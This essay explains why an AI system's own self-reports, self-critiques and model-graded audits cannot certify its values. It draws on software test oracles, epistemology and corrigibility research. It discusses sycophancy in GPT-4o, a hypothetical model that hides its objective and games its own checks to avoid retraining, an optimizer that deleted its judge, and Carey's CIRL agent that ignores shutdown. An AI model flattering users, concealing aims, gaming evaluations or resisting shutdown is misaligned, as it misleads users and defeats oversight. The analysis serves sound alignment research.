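# Why a system's own diagnostics cannot certify that its values are correct

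## What a check compares a system against

In a self-check, an AI system, a copy of it or a closely related system judges whether the original system's aims and conduct are right. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, rely a good deal on self-checks because the models produce far more text than people can read. Self-checks do find errors, but *certifying* a system's values means giving strong positive evidence that the values are correct. A check that finds no errors may fall well short of that, by an amount that depends on what the check compares the system against.

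Suppose a company trains a model on its users' ratings, and the users tend to give high ratings to answers that please them. One user shows the model a weak business plan, and the model calls it brilliant. The company then has the model grade its own answer for quality, and the model gives it nine out of ten. The grading worked as the training shaped it, because the model learned from the ratings that a good answer is one that pleases the user, and this answer did. If the model or a copy of it grades the answer again, the result will probably be another nine.

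In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it fawned on them. The update included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to the company's account as Willison (2025) quotes it. *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI's own report, says the company believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Its evaluations before launch "generally looked good", and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item, recounts that some human testers found the model slightly "off", but they had no explicit instructions to look for flattery, and OpenAI let the users' approval decide the launch. The user trial was unlikely to catch the defect because it measured approval, and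 the defect was that the model sought approval too much.

### Test oracles

Software testers faced this difficulty long before there were chatbots. Testing a program means giving it an input and deciding whether the output is right. A *test oracle* is whatever the tester relies on to decide, such as a specification, a trusted program, a general rule or a person. The term dates from a 1978 paper by William Howden. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of finding a test oracle for a system whose right outputs are unknown or hard to determine. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues gathered 694 publications on the subject and sorted test oracles into specified, derived and implicit ones, with the human tester as the last resort.

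A specified test oracle comes from a formal description of what the program should do. In one of the survey's examples, the program uses a stack, a pile of items where it can add ("push") an item to the top or remove ("pop") the top one. Under one axiom in the specification, pushing an item and then popping it gives back the original stack, unless the stack was already full. The tester runs the program's own push and pop and compares the result with the axiom. The tester gains some assurance if they agree, but a disagreement means there is a defect in the program or in the axiom, and the comparison alone doesn't show which.

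Often there is no specification, or only one that went out of date years ago, so testers derive an oracle from something else. In regression testing, they assume that an earlier version of the program was right and check that the new version still does the same thing. Testers can also compare the program with a second one that another team wrote independently, or use a metamorphic relation, which is a rule that relates the outputs of several runs.

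An implicit test oracle requires no knowledge of what the program is for. A crash is nearly always a defect, so a tester can throw random inputs at almost any program and watch for crashes. An exception is a system designed to find crashes, where a crash may be the desired result. The remaining kind is the human oracle, a tester who looks at an output and decides whether it is correct. People bring unwritten expectations and knowledge of the field, but they are slow, expensive and fallible. In one study that Barr and colleagues cite, people reviewed rules that a tool had inferred from Java programs and misclassified half of the incorrect ones.

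In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". She called them non-testable, meaning that nobody can test them in the ordinary way without already having the answer. Patel and Hierons (2018), in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, treat that label and the oracle problem as names for the same situation. The research they reviewed offers several ways to find faults without supplying the missing answer, including statistical tests and assertions, which are conditions that a program must satisfy as it runs.

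The problem is especially acute for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Their correctness is often what *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that one request has many acceptable answers, and which ones are acceptable may depend on who is asking. Developers who lack any other oracle commonly use a *model judge*, a language model that grades its own outputs or another model's. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which used a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the judging agreed with itself 98.2% of the time and with the benchmark's own scoring 56.2% of the time. Either the judging or the benchmark could be wrong where they differ, but a developer who looked only at the 98.2% would have badly misjudged how far to trust the verdicts.

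The definitions in the survey by Barr and colleagues precisely distinguish steady verdicts from correct ones. The ground truth, *G*, is an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict, and *D* is the oracle that a tester actually has. *D* is *sound* if everything it accepts is right, D(a) ⇒ G(a), and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right, G(a) ⇒ D(a). The model that gave its own flattery nine out of ten is an unsound oracle. Many oracles give the right verdict only with some probability, and repetition helps only if each verdict is noticeably more reliable than a coin toss. If independent runs are each right 60% of the time about a certain answer, a majority vote over 101 of them is right about 98% of the time. If each run is right only 40% of the time, the same vote is wrong about 98% of the time, so repetition makes the verdict more consistent but less accurate.

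The problem can get worse when a program acts on the judge's output. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which one model rated codebases on a five-point scale and another, the optimizer, kept rewriting the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. In an early prototype, the optimizer "improved the judge by deleting it". The judge then had nothing to grade against and returned loose prose without any of the expected ratings. The paper's proposed remedy is to treat the judge's opinion as advice and use mechanical rules to make the final decision. This is sensible when a rule can capture what matters, such as whether a rating is present, but it helps much less in determining whether an answer was honest.

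### Verification and validation

The discussion so far has taken the standard itself as given. Engineers use *verification* to mean checking whether a product meets its specification, and *validation* to mean checking whether the specification is what people want. NASA's systems engineering handbook phrases these two questions as "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" Lecture slides from UC Irvine take their definitions from a 1984 paper by the software engineer Barry Boehm. The glossary of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for AI safety, makes the same distinction.

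A product can pass every verification test and still be the wrong product. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell, Dewey and Tegmark apply this point to mathematical proofs about AI agents. Such a proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even if the proof is correct, the agent may be harmful because φ is false of the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to pick up as much dirt as possible can comply by dumping the dirt and picking it up again, so the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. No one can prove that ψ is the right requirement, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" to prove it against.

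Doubts about an AI system's values are doubts about the standard it acts on. The flattering model, for example, acts on the standard that *the user comes away pleased*. Ten thousand tests could confirm that its answers meet this standard without showing that the standard is right. When a model grades itself by its own values, it is verifying its behavior against a specification it also supplied, so a good result is evidence that the model is consistent. Validating the specification requires comparing it with something outside the model, namely what people need or would endorse on reflection.

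Developers don't enter a language model's objectives line by line, so a check has no complete written standard to compare the model against. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes at least three stages in the usual training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large and varied collection. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from curated pairs of instructions and replies. In preference training, it learns from comparisons in which people marked one reply as better than another. The resulting dispositions fit the examples and ratings, including their flaws. Developers can write guidelines and train the model towards them, but the guidelines are never complete. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can’t capture every preference". People also disagree about what is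 good, and new situations keep arising. Words such as "helpful" require judgement in hard cases, and in a self-check the model makes that judgement.

### Faults with a common cause

The training stage that introduces a flaw affects which models share it. The usual suspected source of sycophancy is preference training. Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), studied both people and preference models, which learn to predict the reply a person would choose. Both sometimes favoured a convincingly written sycophantic reply over a correct one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a mechanism in which a reward model learns from such comparisons that agreement is good. Further training then increases agreement if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-scoring replies the language model already tends to produce.

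Two papers from November 2026 complicate this account. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference datasets and finds that the preference for agreement was uneven and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* compares several open models at successive stages of training and traces most of the sycophancy to pre-training and fine-tuning, with preference training in a secondary role. Preference training can still amplify a tendency that the earlier stages produced. But if that tendency comes largely from the pre-training text and the sample replies used in fine-tuning, a judge model from another company may have acquired it too, even if that company used quite different human raters.

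In fault-tolerant computing, a *fault* is a defect in a system and a *failure* is a wrong output that the defect causes. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), allow that a specification can also contain faults. They count it as a failure when a system does exactly what its specification requires but users find the result unacceptable, and they add that people may recognise the failure only afterwards, from its consequences.

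The ordinary defence against faults is redundancy, which means running several components side by side and comparing them. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the comparison reveals the faulty one. A *common-mode failure* occurs when components meant to back each other up fail together from one shared cause. Their errors then look alike, so the comparison doesn't detect them. Identical machines protect well against burnt-out chips, which fail one at a time, but not against a reproducible design defect, which every machine contains. For design defects, Avižienis and colleagues prescribe separate designs, though an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in the 1980s found that even these can fail together. A mistaken value that a model acquired in training is like a design defect, because every copy of the model has it.

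### Three kinds of check, three kinds of flaw

Self-checks on language models take a few common forms. A *self-report* is a model's answer to questions about its own aims or conduct, such as whether it ever distorts the truth to please users. *Self-critique* is a model's assessment of its own output, such as the nine out of ten for the praise of the business plan. A *model-graded audit* is a larger search for bad behaviour or hidden aims in which models do some or all of the probing and grading. Typically, one model invents awkward situations, the model under test responds, and a judge scores the transcripts.

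What these checks can reveal depends on the kind of flaw, and any of three kinds could have produced the praise for the business plan. It might be a *slip*, where the model has the right standard but fails to meet it in a given case, here by going along with the user's enthusiasm. Self-critique has a real chance of catching a slip, because the grader can apply the standard that the writer neglected. Some evidence suggests that current models have such a standard available, at least once someone spells it out. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), models scoring replies on an explicit sycophancy scale clearly separated the neutral or moderately supportive ones from those designed to flatter. However, the flattery was deliberate and some of it extreme, and the scale specified what to look for. The result is therefore encouraging about catching gross slips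 with pointed questions, but less encouraging about a model that has to decide, unprompted, whether an answer was any good.

The trouble might instead be a *shared wrong standard*, where the model acts on a mistaken standard and the checker judges by the same one. If asked whether it serves its users well, the model sincerely answers yes, because by its own standard it does, so its self-report is useless for finding the mistake. In self-critique, the model approves the answer for the same reason it wrote it. An audit does better only to the extent that its judge learned what a good answer is from somewhere else. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports a strong correlation between how well models generate answers and how well they evaluate them. This gives some support to the idea that writing and grading draw on the same standard, since one would expect such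 a correlation if they did. But the correlation is in overall skill, so it does not establish that a model's particular mistakes as a writer recur when it grades.

Or the model might have a *concealed objective*, meaning that it knows its aim differs from what its developers want and hides this. Perhaps it can tell that the plan is weak, but flatters because high ratings make the developers less likely to retrain it. Its self-report is then false, and its self-critique will be as harsh or as lenient as suits its aim. It may even criticize its own flattery when it expects someone to read the critique. A copy that serves as auditor has the same motive to hide the objective. In one respect, this case is more hopeful than a shared wrong standard, because the information that something is wrong exists inside the model. A well-chosen question, a lapse in the concealment or an inspection of the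 model's internal workings might reveal it. A model that sincerely mistakes pleasing people for helping them contains no such information, so the evidence against it has to come from people who judge differently, or from an *answer key*, a set of labels that someone fixed independently of the system under test.

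## The argument that passing one's own test proves little

A model that mistakes pleasing people for helping them can pass its own check as easily as a model that helps them. Someone who sees only the pass can't tell which model produced it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A passed check is evidence of good values only if a system with bad values would have been less likely to pass.
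2. A system that acts on a mistaken standard, and is its own judge by that standard, passes about as often as a system with the right one.
3. A system that conceals its objective, and knows what the check looks for, passes at least as often as a system with nothing to hide.
4. So a system's passing its own check is little or no evidence that its values are good.

The conclusion is only that a system passing its own test gives little reason to think its values are good. The values may well be good, and self-critique may still catch slips.

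### The premises in numbers

The first premise follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a passed check it can take this form:

odds of wrong values after a pass = odds before × P(pass | wrong values) ÷ P(pass | right values)

P(pass | wrong values) is the probability that a system passes if its values are wrong. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a system's values are wrong, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that systems with the right values pass 98% of the time. How much a pass should change the developer's estimate then depends on how often systems with wrong values pass.

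| Situation | Share of wrong-valued systems that pass | Chance of wrong values after a pass | Chance of wrong values after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker shares the mistaken standard | 98% | 10% | 10% |
| The checker is independent | 30% | 3.3% | 79.5% |
| The system conceals its objective and always passes | 100% | 10.2% | 0% |

When the checker uses the same standard as the system, the two probabilities in the formula are equal and cancel out, so the chance stays at 10% however many times the system passes.

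Suppose the independent checker tests 1,000 systems, of which 100 have wrong values. It passes 30 of those 100 and 882 of the 900 good ones, so about 3.3% of the 912 systems that pass are bad. A second check would reduce that to about 1% if its errors were independent of the first's. If the two checkers tend to accept the same bad outputs (false agreement), passing the second check is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on how far their errors overlap.

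The concealing system is the odd case, because passing a test makes it very slightly more likely that the system's values are wrong. Honest systems occasionally fail a test and a concealing one never does, so the concealing system is more likely to pass. The effect of one pass is negligible, but if honest systems fail independently on each test, fifty passes in a row raise the chance of wrong values from 10% to about 23%.

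None of these percentages can come from the system under test. To learn that a check passes 30% of bad systems, a developer has to try it on systems already known to be bad.

The second premise is a claim about how models work, and it is exactly true only when the checker applies the same standard that produced the behaviour. A copy that grades an answer without further guidance comes close to this. A judge that has different training or uses an explicit scale may apply a different standard, in which case the share of bad systems that pass falls between 30% and 98%, or lower, and can only be determined by measurement.

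The third premise holds only if the system can recognise a check and adjust to it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that behaviour alone cannot identify a system's underlying aims if the system can tell when someone is testing it. Real systems may conceal their values less well than assumed in the table. If a concealing system fails the check one time in five, a pass lowers the chance of wrong values from 10% to 8.3%, which is only slightly reassuring.

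### A second copy of the morning paper

Philosophers met the same difficulty with human memory and perception. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein asks whether looking a word up in an imaginary dictionary could justify using it. He answers that "justification consists in appealing to something independent" (quoted in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*). Someone unsure of a train's departure time might picture the timetable, but the picture is also a memory, and it can't confirm the first one if it can't be tested itself. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true.

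Wittgenstein was arguing against the idea of a private language, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains as a language whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know. The newspaper example makes sense without that context. A second copy of the paper would expose a smudge or misprint found only in the first, but not a reporter's mistake, which is in every copy. Self-critique can catch a slip in roughly the way a second copy catches a smudge.

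Jonathan Vogel gave the problem its best-known modern form in 2000, with a driver called Roxanne. Her fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to think so. She sees that it reads "F", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. She does this every day and infers from the perfect record that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts, Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyes and gauge are both reliable, so reliabilism implies that every step is justified, even though she never checks the tank any other way.

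Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, suggests that the problem here is a "no-lose investigation". The investigator starts without justification for a claim, but knows in advance that nothing she finds will count against it and that, if it is true, she will end up with justification for it. Titelbaum objects on an old principle: "If an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either." This is another form of the first premise of the argument about self-checks, and Titelbaum connects it with Karl Popper's demand that a testable theory be falsifiable.

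Titelbaum's other example is closer to a concealed objective. A king has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if the rumour is right and to invent convincing ones if it is wrong. Every story the jester tells is true, but the king still learns nothing about the rumour, because he would have heard similarly convincing stories if it were wrong.

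Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, imagines testing one's own colour vision with a stack of coloured cards. The first card looks red, so the tester concludes that it is red and that their eyes worked correctly, then reasons the same way about every other card. Cohen finds no bad step in this reasoning. But anyone entitled to move from "it looks red" to "it is red" already had, before turning over a card, whatever reason there was to think that looks and colours match. The test therefore adds no support for trusting their eyes.

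### Can circular support ever be worth something?

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, is more generous toward arguments that defend the reliability of a source of belief with premises drawn from that same source. For example, someone might list many beliefs that people formed through their senses, look again to see which were true, find that 97% were, and conclude that the senses are reliable. The conclusion isn't among the premises, but anyone who accepts the premises is already relying on it in practice.

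Alston argues that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose a person needs only an ordinary sensory experience, and no reason for doubt, to be justified in believing there is a tree outside. Then she can be justified in believing all the premises without first establishing that her senses are reliable, and she can draw the conclusion from them. But the argument cannot rationally persuade someone who really doubts the senses, because that person will reject the premises too.

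Alston later admitted that this offered little reassurance. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia quotes, he observes that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its own record can show that too. People who ask whether a source is reliable want to separate trustworthy sources from the rest, and this kind of argument doesn't help them do it. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* contends that accepting such arguments has even worse consequences than Alston thought.

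The main replies to Vogel and Cohen differ over what to give up. James Van Cleve accepts some easy knowledge of this kind because he thinks the alternative is scepticism about everything. Ernest Sosa distinguishes "animal" knowledge, which requires only a true belief from a reliable process, from "reflective" knowledge, which also requires a coherent view of one's own reliability. Crispin Wright holds that people are entitled to trust basic faculties such as perception without any evidence. Peter Markie and James Pryor think the circular arguments are acceptable reasoning and fail only to persuade doubters. Michael Bergmann adds that if a person has reason to distrust a source, the source cannot remove that distrust. The encyclopedia concludes that none of the solutions is completely satisfactory. Even though Roxanne doesn't doubt her gauge, it still seems wrong that she could find out whether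 it works by reading it.

A developer doesn't need this philosophical dispute settled to decide whether to release a model. The developer is asking whether to trust the model, which is the doubter's position, and Alston agrees that a circular argument has no power there. Wright's entitlement to trust without evidence is of little help either. It may be reasonable to trust one's own eyes by default, but few people would trust a newly trained model that way.

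### Why a failure can tell more than a pass

Unlike Roxanne's procedure, some self-tests can give an unfavorable result. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) distinguishes bootstrapping from *self-verification*, in which one asks a source whether it is reliable. Bootstrapping roughly corresponds to a model's self-critique, and self-verification to its self-report.

Barnett sets the problem on an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. A visitor meets an islander who is equally likely to be either, and asks, "Are you a knight?" Every knight says yes, and so do half of the fools. A yes therefore raises the chance that the islander is a knight only from one half to two thirds, while a no proves that the islander is a fool, because no knight would give that answer.

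The support disappears if some islanders are reliably wrong. Suppose the islander is equally likely to be a knight, a fool or a knave who always answers incorrectly. A knave will say that he is a knight, because that is false. A yes therefore raises the chance that the islander is a knight from a third to 40%, but it raises the chance that he is a knave by the same amount, so the visitor has no more reason than before to believe his other answers.

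A model with a mistaken standard is more like the knave than the fool, because its errors follow a pattern. Cohen makes the same point about the coloured cards. Someone with unstable colour vision may notice that objects seem to change colour, so the absence of such changes is slight evidence that their eyes work. But someone who always saw red things as green would notice no changes, and the test would miss the error.

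A numerical example shows the same asymmetry. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having the wrong values, and a developer asks it about its aims in many different wordings. Systems with the right values contradict themselves in 1% of such interviews, and systems with wrong values in 5%. A contradiction then raises the chance of wrong values to about 36%, while a consistent interview lowers it only to 9.6%. Bayes' theorem requires these two probabilities, weighted by how often each result occurs, to average to the original 10%, so if a failure raises the probability, a pass must lower it. But when failures are rare, a pass lowers it only slightly.

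A contradiction is also useful without any percentages, because it shows that at least one of the two answers is false. It doesn't show which one, or whether the cause is the model's values or a careless reply. In the first row of the table, a failure leaves the chance of wrong values at 10%, because good and bad systems fail equally often, but it may still reveal a bad answer that needs fixing. The 0% in the last row may be too low, because it assumes that a concealing system never fails. A shrewder one might fail occasionally to seem candid.

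The case against self-certification doesn't depend on Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, though people sometimes cite it as the basis. The theorem is that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that can be listed mechanically, cannot prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency, so such a proof would offer no reassurance, whereas a proof of a contradiction would show that the system is inconsistent. Self-certification is similar in this respect. But the theorem concerns what follows from fixed axioms, and a language model that answers questions about its aims isn't deriving theorems. Consistency is also a much weaker property than having good values. The evidential argument doesn't need the theorem, because it applies just as well to a fuel gauge, which doesn't derive theorems either.

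### Humans cannot certify their own values either

If the argument works against AI systems, it seems to work against people too, because they assess their moral beliefs with the same moral sense that produced them. Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if any otherwise sound argument for its reliability has to rely on that source, and he suggests that perception, memory and reasoning are all basic. Moral judgement may well be basic too. If self-checks can't certify values, people can't certify their own, and it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine.

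The objection's premise is correct, but its conclusion doesn't follow. The argument doesn't imply that an agent who cannot certify its values must have bad ones or must stop acting on them. Mogensen and MacAskill discuss a related worry, that evolution shaped human moral beliefs for reasons unconnected with their truth. They suggest that an argument of this kind, if successful, should lower confidence in the moral theories it affects, but plausibly never to zero. A person who takes the worry seriously can be less sure of her values and still live by them.

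The person and the developer are also in different positions. Barnett considers requiring prior evidence of reliability only for external sources, such as gauges and other people's testimony, and not for one's own faculties. A person can't step outside her own mind to judge it, but a developer is already outside the model and can compare it with other things, much as Roxanne could have put a dipstick in the tank.

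People similarly check one another's values by arguing, living with the consequences of one another's choices, and hearing from those whom their choices hurt. These checks help somewhat because people's errors partly differ. They help less where people share an error, as users did when they rewarded GPT-4o's flattery with approval. The objection therefore still partly applies to outside checks, which can show that a model departs from what people value but not that people value the right things. If nearly everyone holds a mistaken moral view and a model learns it from them, human reviewers will pass the model for the same reason that it passes itself.

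### A system that doubts its own values

Perhaps a system doesn't need certified values if it treats its values as possibly wrong. Developers could build it to be uncertain about what people want and to treat people's corrections as information. Suppose an assistant estimates that a hotel booking has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Booking at once is worth 1 on average. If the assistant asks first, and the user reliably vetoes bad bookings, the average rises to 7. The assistant defers because it expects the user to have information that it lacks. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that, under certain assumptions, such a system has an incentive to let people switch it off.

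In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines what happens when a system's uncertainty about a person's preferences contains a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI system learns a person's goals by interacting with that person. In one of Carey's games, the system can take a safe path worth 1 to the human or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ. θ represents an aspect of the human's preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky path brings either a gain of 2 or a loss of 50. The system doesn't know θ, but it can learn about it from the human's instructions.

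In one case out of ten, however, a programmer has made a sign error, and the system works with 2 + 52θ instead. It now values the risky path at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that path whatever it learns about θ and continues even if the human tells it to shut down. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games, and the loss of 50 in those games lowers the average by 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, they lose on average however well they play. The system was uncertain about θ, as its designers intended, but not about the sign. Carey notes that, with a small change to the game, a mistaken *prior* (the probabilities the system starts with) causes the same problem.

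Carey then examines a self-check that Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed as a safeguard. For a fixed number of steps, the system does what the human recommends. It then checks whether its model of the human predicted those recommendations accurately. If so, it begins to act on its own judgement, and if not, it defers from then on. Carey imagines a system that mistakenly gives two actions the same label, although one is better than the other. Whenever it chooses that label, it performs the worse action. The human recommends the better action every time, and the system records the shared label, which matches its prediction. Because the labelling error also affects the record used for the check, the system's accuracy comes out as perfect. It passes and then performs the worse action for as long as it runs.

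One remedy is to stop relying on the system's judgement about when to defer. In Carey's game, the human earns 0.9 on average when the system has a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown instructions. This works less well if the system can find a route that avoids the shutdown button, as it does in other versions of the game. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a system with no incentive to avoid or disable it.

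Later work states the conditions for deference more exactly. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL system accepts shutdown if, among other assumptions, the human never asks for it needlessly and the system controls whether it actually shuts down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a negative result for simple agents that maximise expected reward, when shutdown earns nothing and the agent's measure of reward scores even catastrophes positively.

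A separate problem is called *fully updated deference*. An uncertain system defers to people because they can still teach it something. Once it has learned all it expects to learn, it has no reason to defer, and if it foresees this, it may resist shutdown earlier so that it can finish learning. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is sincerely unsure which colour that is and would welcome more information, but it has no doubt about making paperclips.

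Defenders of value uncertainty can fairly reply that a system should have the right values by the time it stops deferring, provided its list of possible human values includes the true ones and it learns from good evidence. A contributor to the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* grants that uncertainty makes a difference only while there is more to learn, but doesn't find the deference problem very compelling. Carey's analysis is compatible with this reply, since the reassuring theorems do hold for a system with correct beliefs about what it is uncertain of. But that condition is hard to meet, because a system that is unsure which candidate on its list is right can't tell from that doubt that the right one is missing, and it would use the same list to judge whether its doubts are adequate.

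### Knowing what people value without acting on it

The second premise assumed that a system checks itself by the standard it acts on, but it may have other standards available. A language model learns from a great deal of human writing, including many accounts of what people want and resent. The model that praises a weak business plan may be able to predict that a careful investor would turn it down. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, a forum question, describes learning human values as the easy step, because even a permanently misaligned agent would have reasons to learn them. An agent that wants people's cooperation does better if it knows what they care about.

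This is the most damaging of the three objections, because a check that can draw on such knowledge no longer compares the behaviour with the standard that produced it. Suppose that skilful questioning reveals the problem in 40% of systems with wrong values, so 60% still pass. If good systems pass 98% of the time, as before, a pass lowers the chance of wrong values from 10% to 6.4%. This reduction is much smaller than the one from an independent check in the table, but it means that a model's answers about itself can be real evidence about its values.

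Whether the model's answers reveal what it knows depends on the question and on the model's reasons for answering. If the flattering model sincerely equates good answers with pleasing ones, "Was that a good answer?" will probably get another yes, while "Would a careful investor fund this plan?" may get a no. But someone has to think of the second question, notice that the two replies conflict, and decide that the investor's opinion should count for more than the user's pleasure. The standard therefore still comes from the person asking, even though the model supplies the fact about investors.

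A model's knowledge of human values becomes dangerous if the model has a concealed objective, because it can use that knowledge to answer as a well-behaved model would. We should therefore expect a high score on a test of human values from a skilled deceiver as well as from an honest model. The knowledge helps the developer only if some question, incentive or inspection extracts it against the model's interest. Researchers can measure how often that happens by using *planted objectives*, which they choose and give to a model so that they know the true answer before they ask.

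## Mathematical results on checking without an answer key

Planting an objective is one way to make an answer key. Some tasks don't need one, because a checker can detect a wrong output without having the right one. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved many results on when this is possible and on which errors go undetected when several checkers share them.

### Program checkers

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) describes *program checkers*, which test the output of an untrusted program. A checker receives the program, an input and the program's output for that input. It may make random choices and run the program again on related inputs. It must accept if the program is right on every input, and it must reject with high probability if this particular output is wrong, whatever the error is.

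Matrix multiplication can be checked without an answer key. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each takes a billion multiplications by the usual method. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the result with much less computation. Suppose a program reports that A times B is C. The checker picks a random list r of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times r. If C is correct, the two always match, because A(Br) = (AB)r.

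A program multiplies A = [1 2; 3 4] by B = [5 6; 7 8], where semicolons separate the rows, and returns C = [19 22; 43 51] instead of the correct product, [19 22; 43 50]. If the checker uses r = (1, 1), it finds that Br = (11, 15), A(Br) = (41, 93) and Cr = (41, 94), so C must be wrong. If it uses r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr both equal (19, 43), and it misses the error.

If C is wrong, at most half of the possible lists miss the error. Suppose the entry of C in row i and column j is wrong, and hold every entry of r fixed except the jth. Switching the jth entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the gap between A(Br) and Cr in row i, so the gap can't be zero both times. If several entries in the row are wrong, the same reasoning works for any of them. Twenty independent lists therefore miss an error less than once in a million times, using about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. UC Davis'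 *Lecture 11* gives a stronger version, in which the entries of r come from a larger set of numbers and a single list misses an error with probability at most one divided by the size of that set. This version assumes exact arithmetic.

The method works because the definition of a matrix product determines whether any possible C is correct. The same lecture uses sorting to show that a partial definition isn't enough. A program that ignores its input and returns 1, 2, 3 passes any test of whether its output is in order, so the checker must also confirm that the output contains the same items as the input. That omission is easy to see in sorting, but no one has a complete list of what good values require, so a test of values may have a similar gap that nobody has noticed.

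Even with a full definition, the choice of tests matters. Suppose a faulty sorting program returns the list 51, 52, … 100, 1, 2, … 50. Every number is in the wrong place, but only one of the 99 neighbouring pairs is out of order, so ten random comparisons of neighbours miss the fault about 90% of the time. In *Spot-Checkers*, Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999) propose picking a random item and looking it up by binary search, which starts in the middle and repeatedly discards the half that couldn't contain the item if the list were in order. The search fails for every number from 1 to 50, so ten searches miss the fault about once in a thousand times.

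Blum and Kannan also required a checker to run much faster than the program it checks. Ergün and colleagues explain that this kind of condition forces a checker to be faster than any correct program for the task, and therefore to be a different program. This rules out checking a program by running a second copy. A language model that grades its own answer doesn't meet the condition, because it grades with the same learned parameters it used to write the answer.

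The program also has to produce C before the checker draws r. If the program had r = (1, 0) in advance, it could fill the second column of C with arbitrary numbers and still pass. A model that can tell which situations are tests has a similar advantage. A checker's guarantee also covers only one output at a time, whereas formal verification, as a grant summary on Grantome explains, establishes correctness on all inputs before the program runs. Even a perfect checker for honesty would certify only individual answers, and a model with a concealed objective may give many honest answers.

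### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation links the outputs of two or more runs of a program, so a tester can check them against each other without a full definition of the right output. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that computes sines. Few people could say whether −0.5365 is the right value for sin(12). But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

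The tester first has to find such a relation. The rest is mechanical. The tester chooses an input, transforms it into a second one, runs the program on both and compares the outputs. Segura and colleagues apply this to a search engine, where adding a word to a query should never increase the number of results. A search for "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, so the relation held. Some relations hold only under certain conditions. For example, swapping the start and the destination shouldn't change the length of the shortest route on a map, as long as there are no one-way streets.

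If a program's outputs violate a relation that correct outputs must satisfy, something is wrong, but satisfying the relation proves very little. For example, a program that returns 0 for every sine satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x), and so does one that returns twice the right value.

A tester could use the same idea on the model that praised a weak business plan. The model's assessment shouldn't depend on who wrote the plan, so the tester submits it twice, once as the user's own work and once as a competitor's. If the model rates it brilliant the first time and weak the second, the tester can tell that at least one assessment is wrong without knowing anything about business. But a model that praises every plan regardless of author would pass this test. The tester also had to supply the principle that authorship is irrelevant, which is a small part of the standard that the check was meant to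 work without.

### False agreement between two checkers

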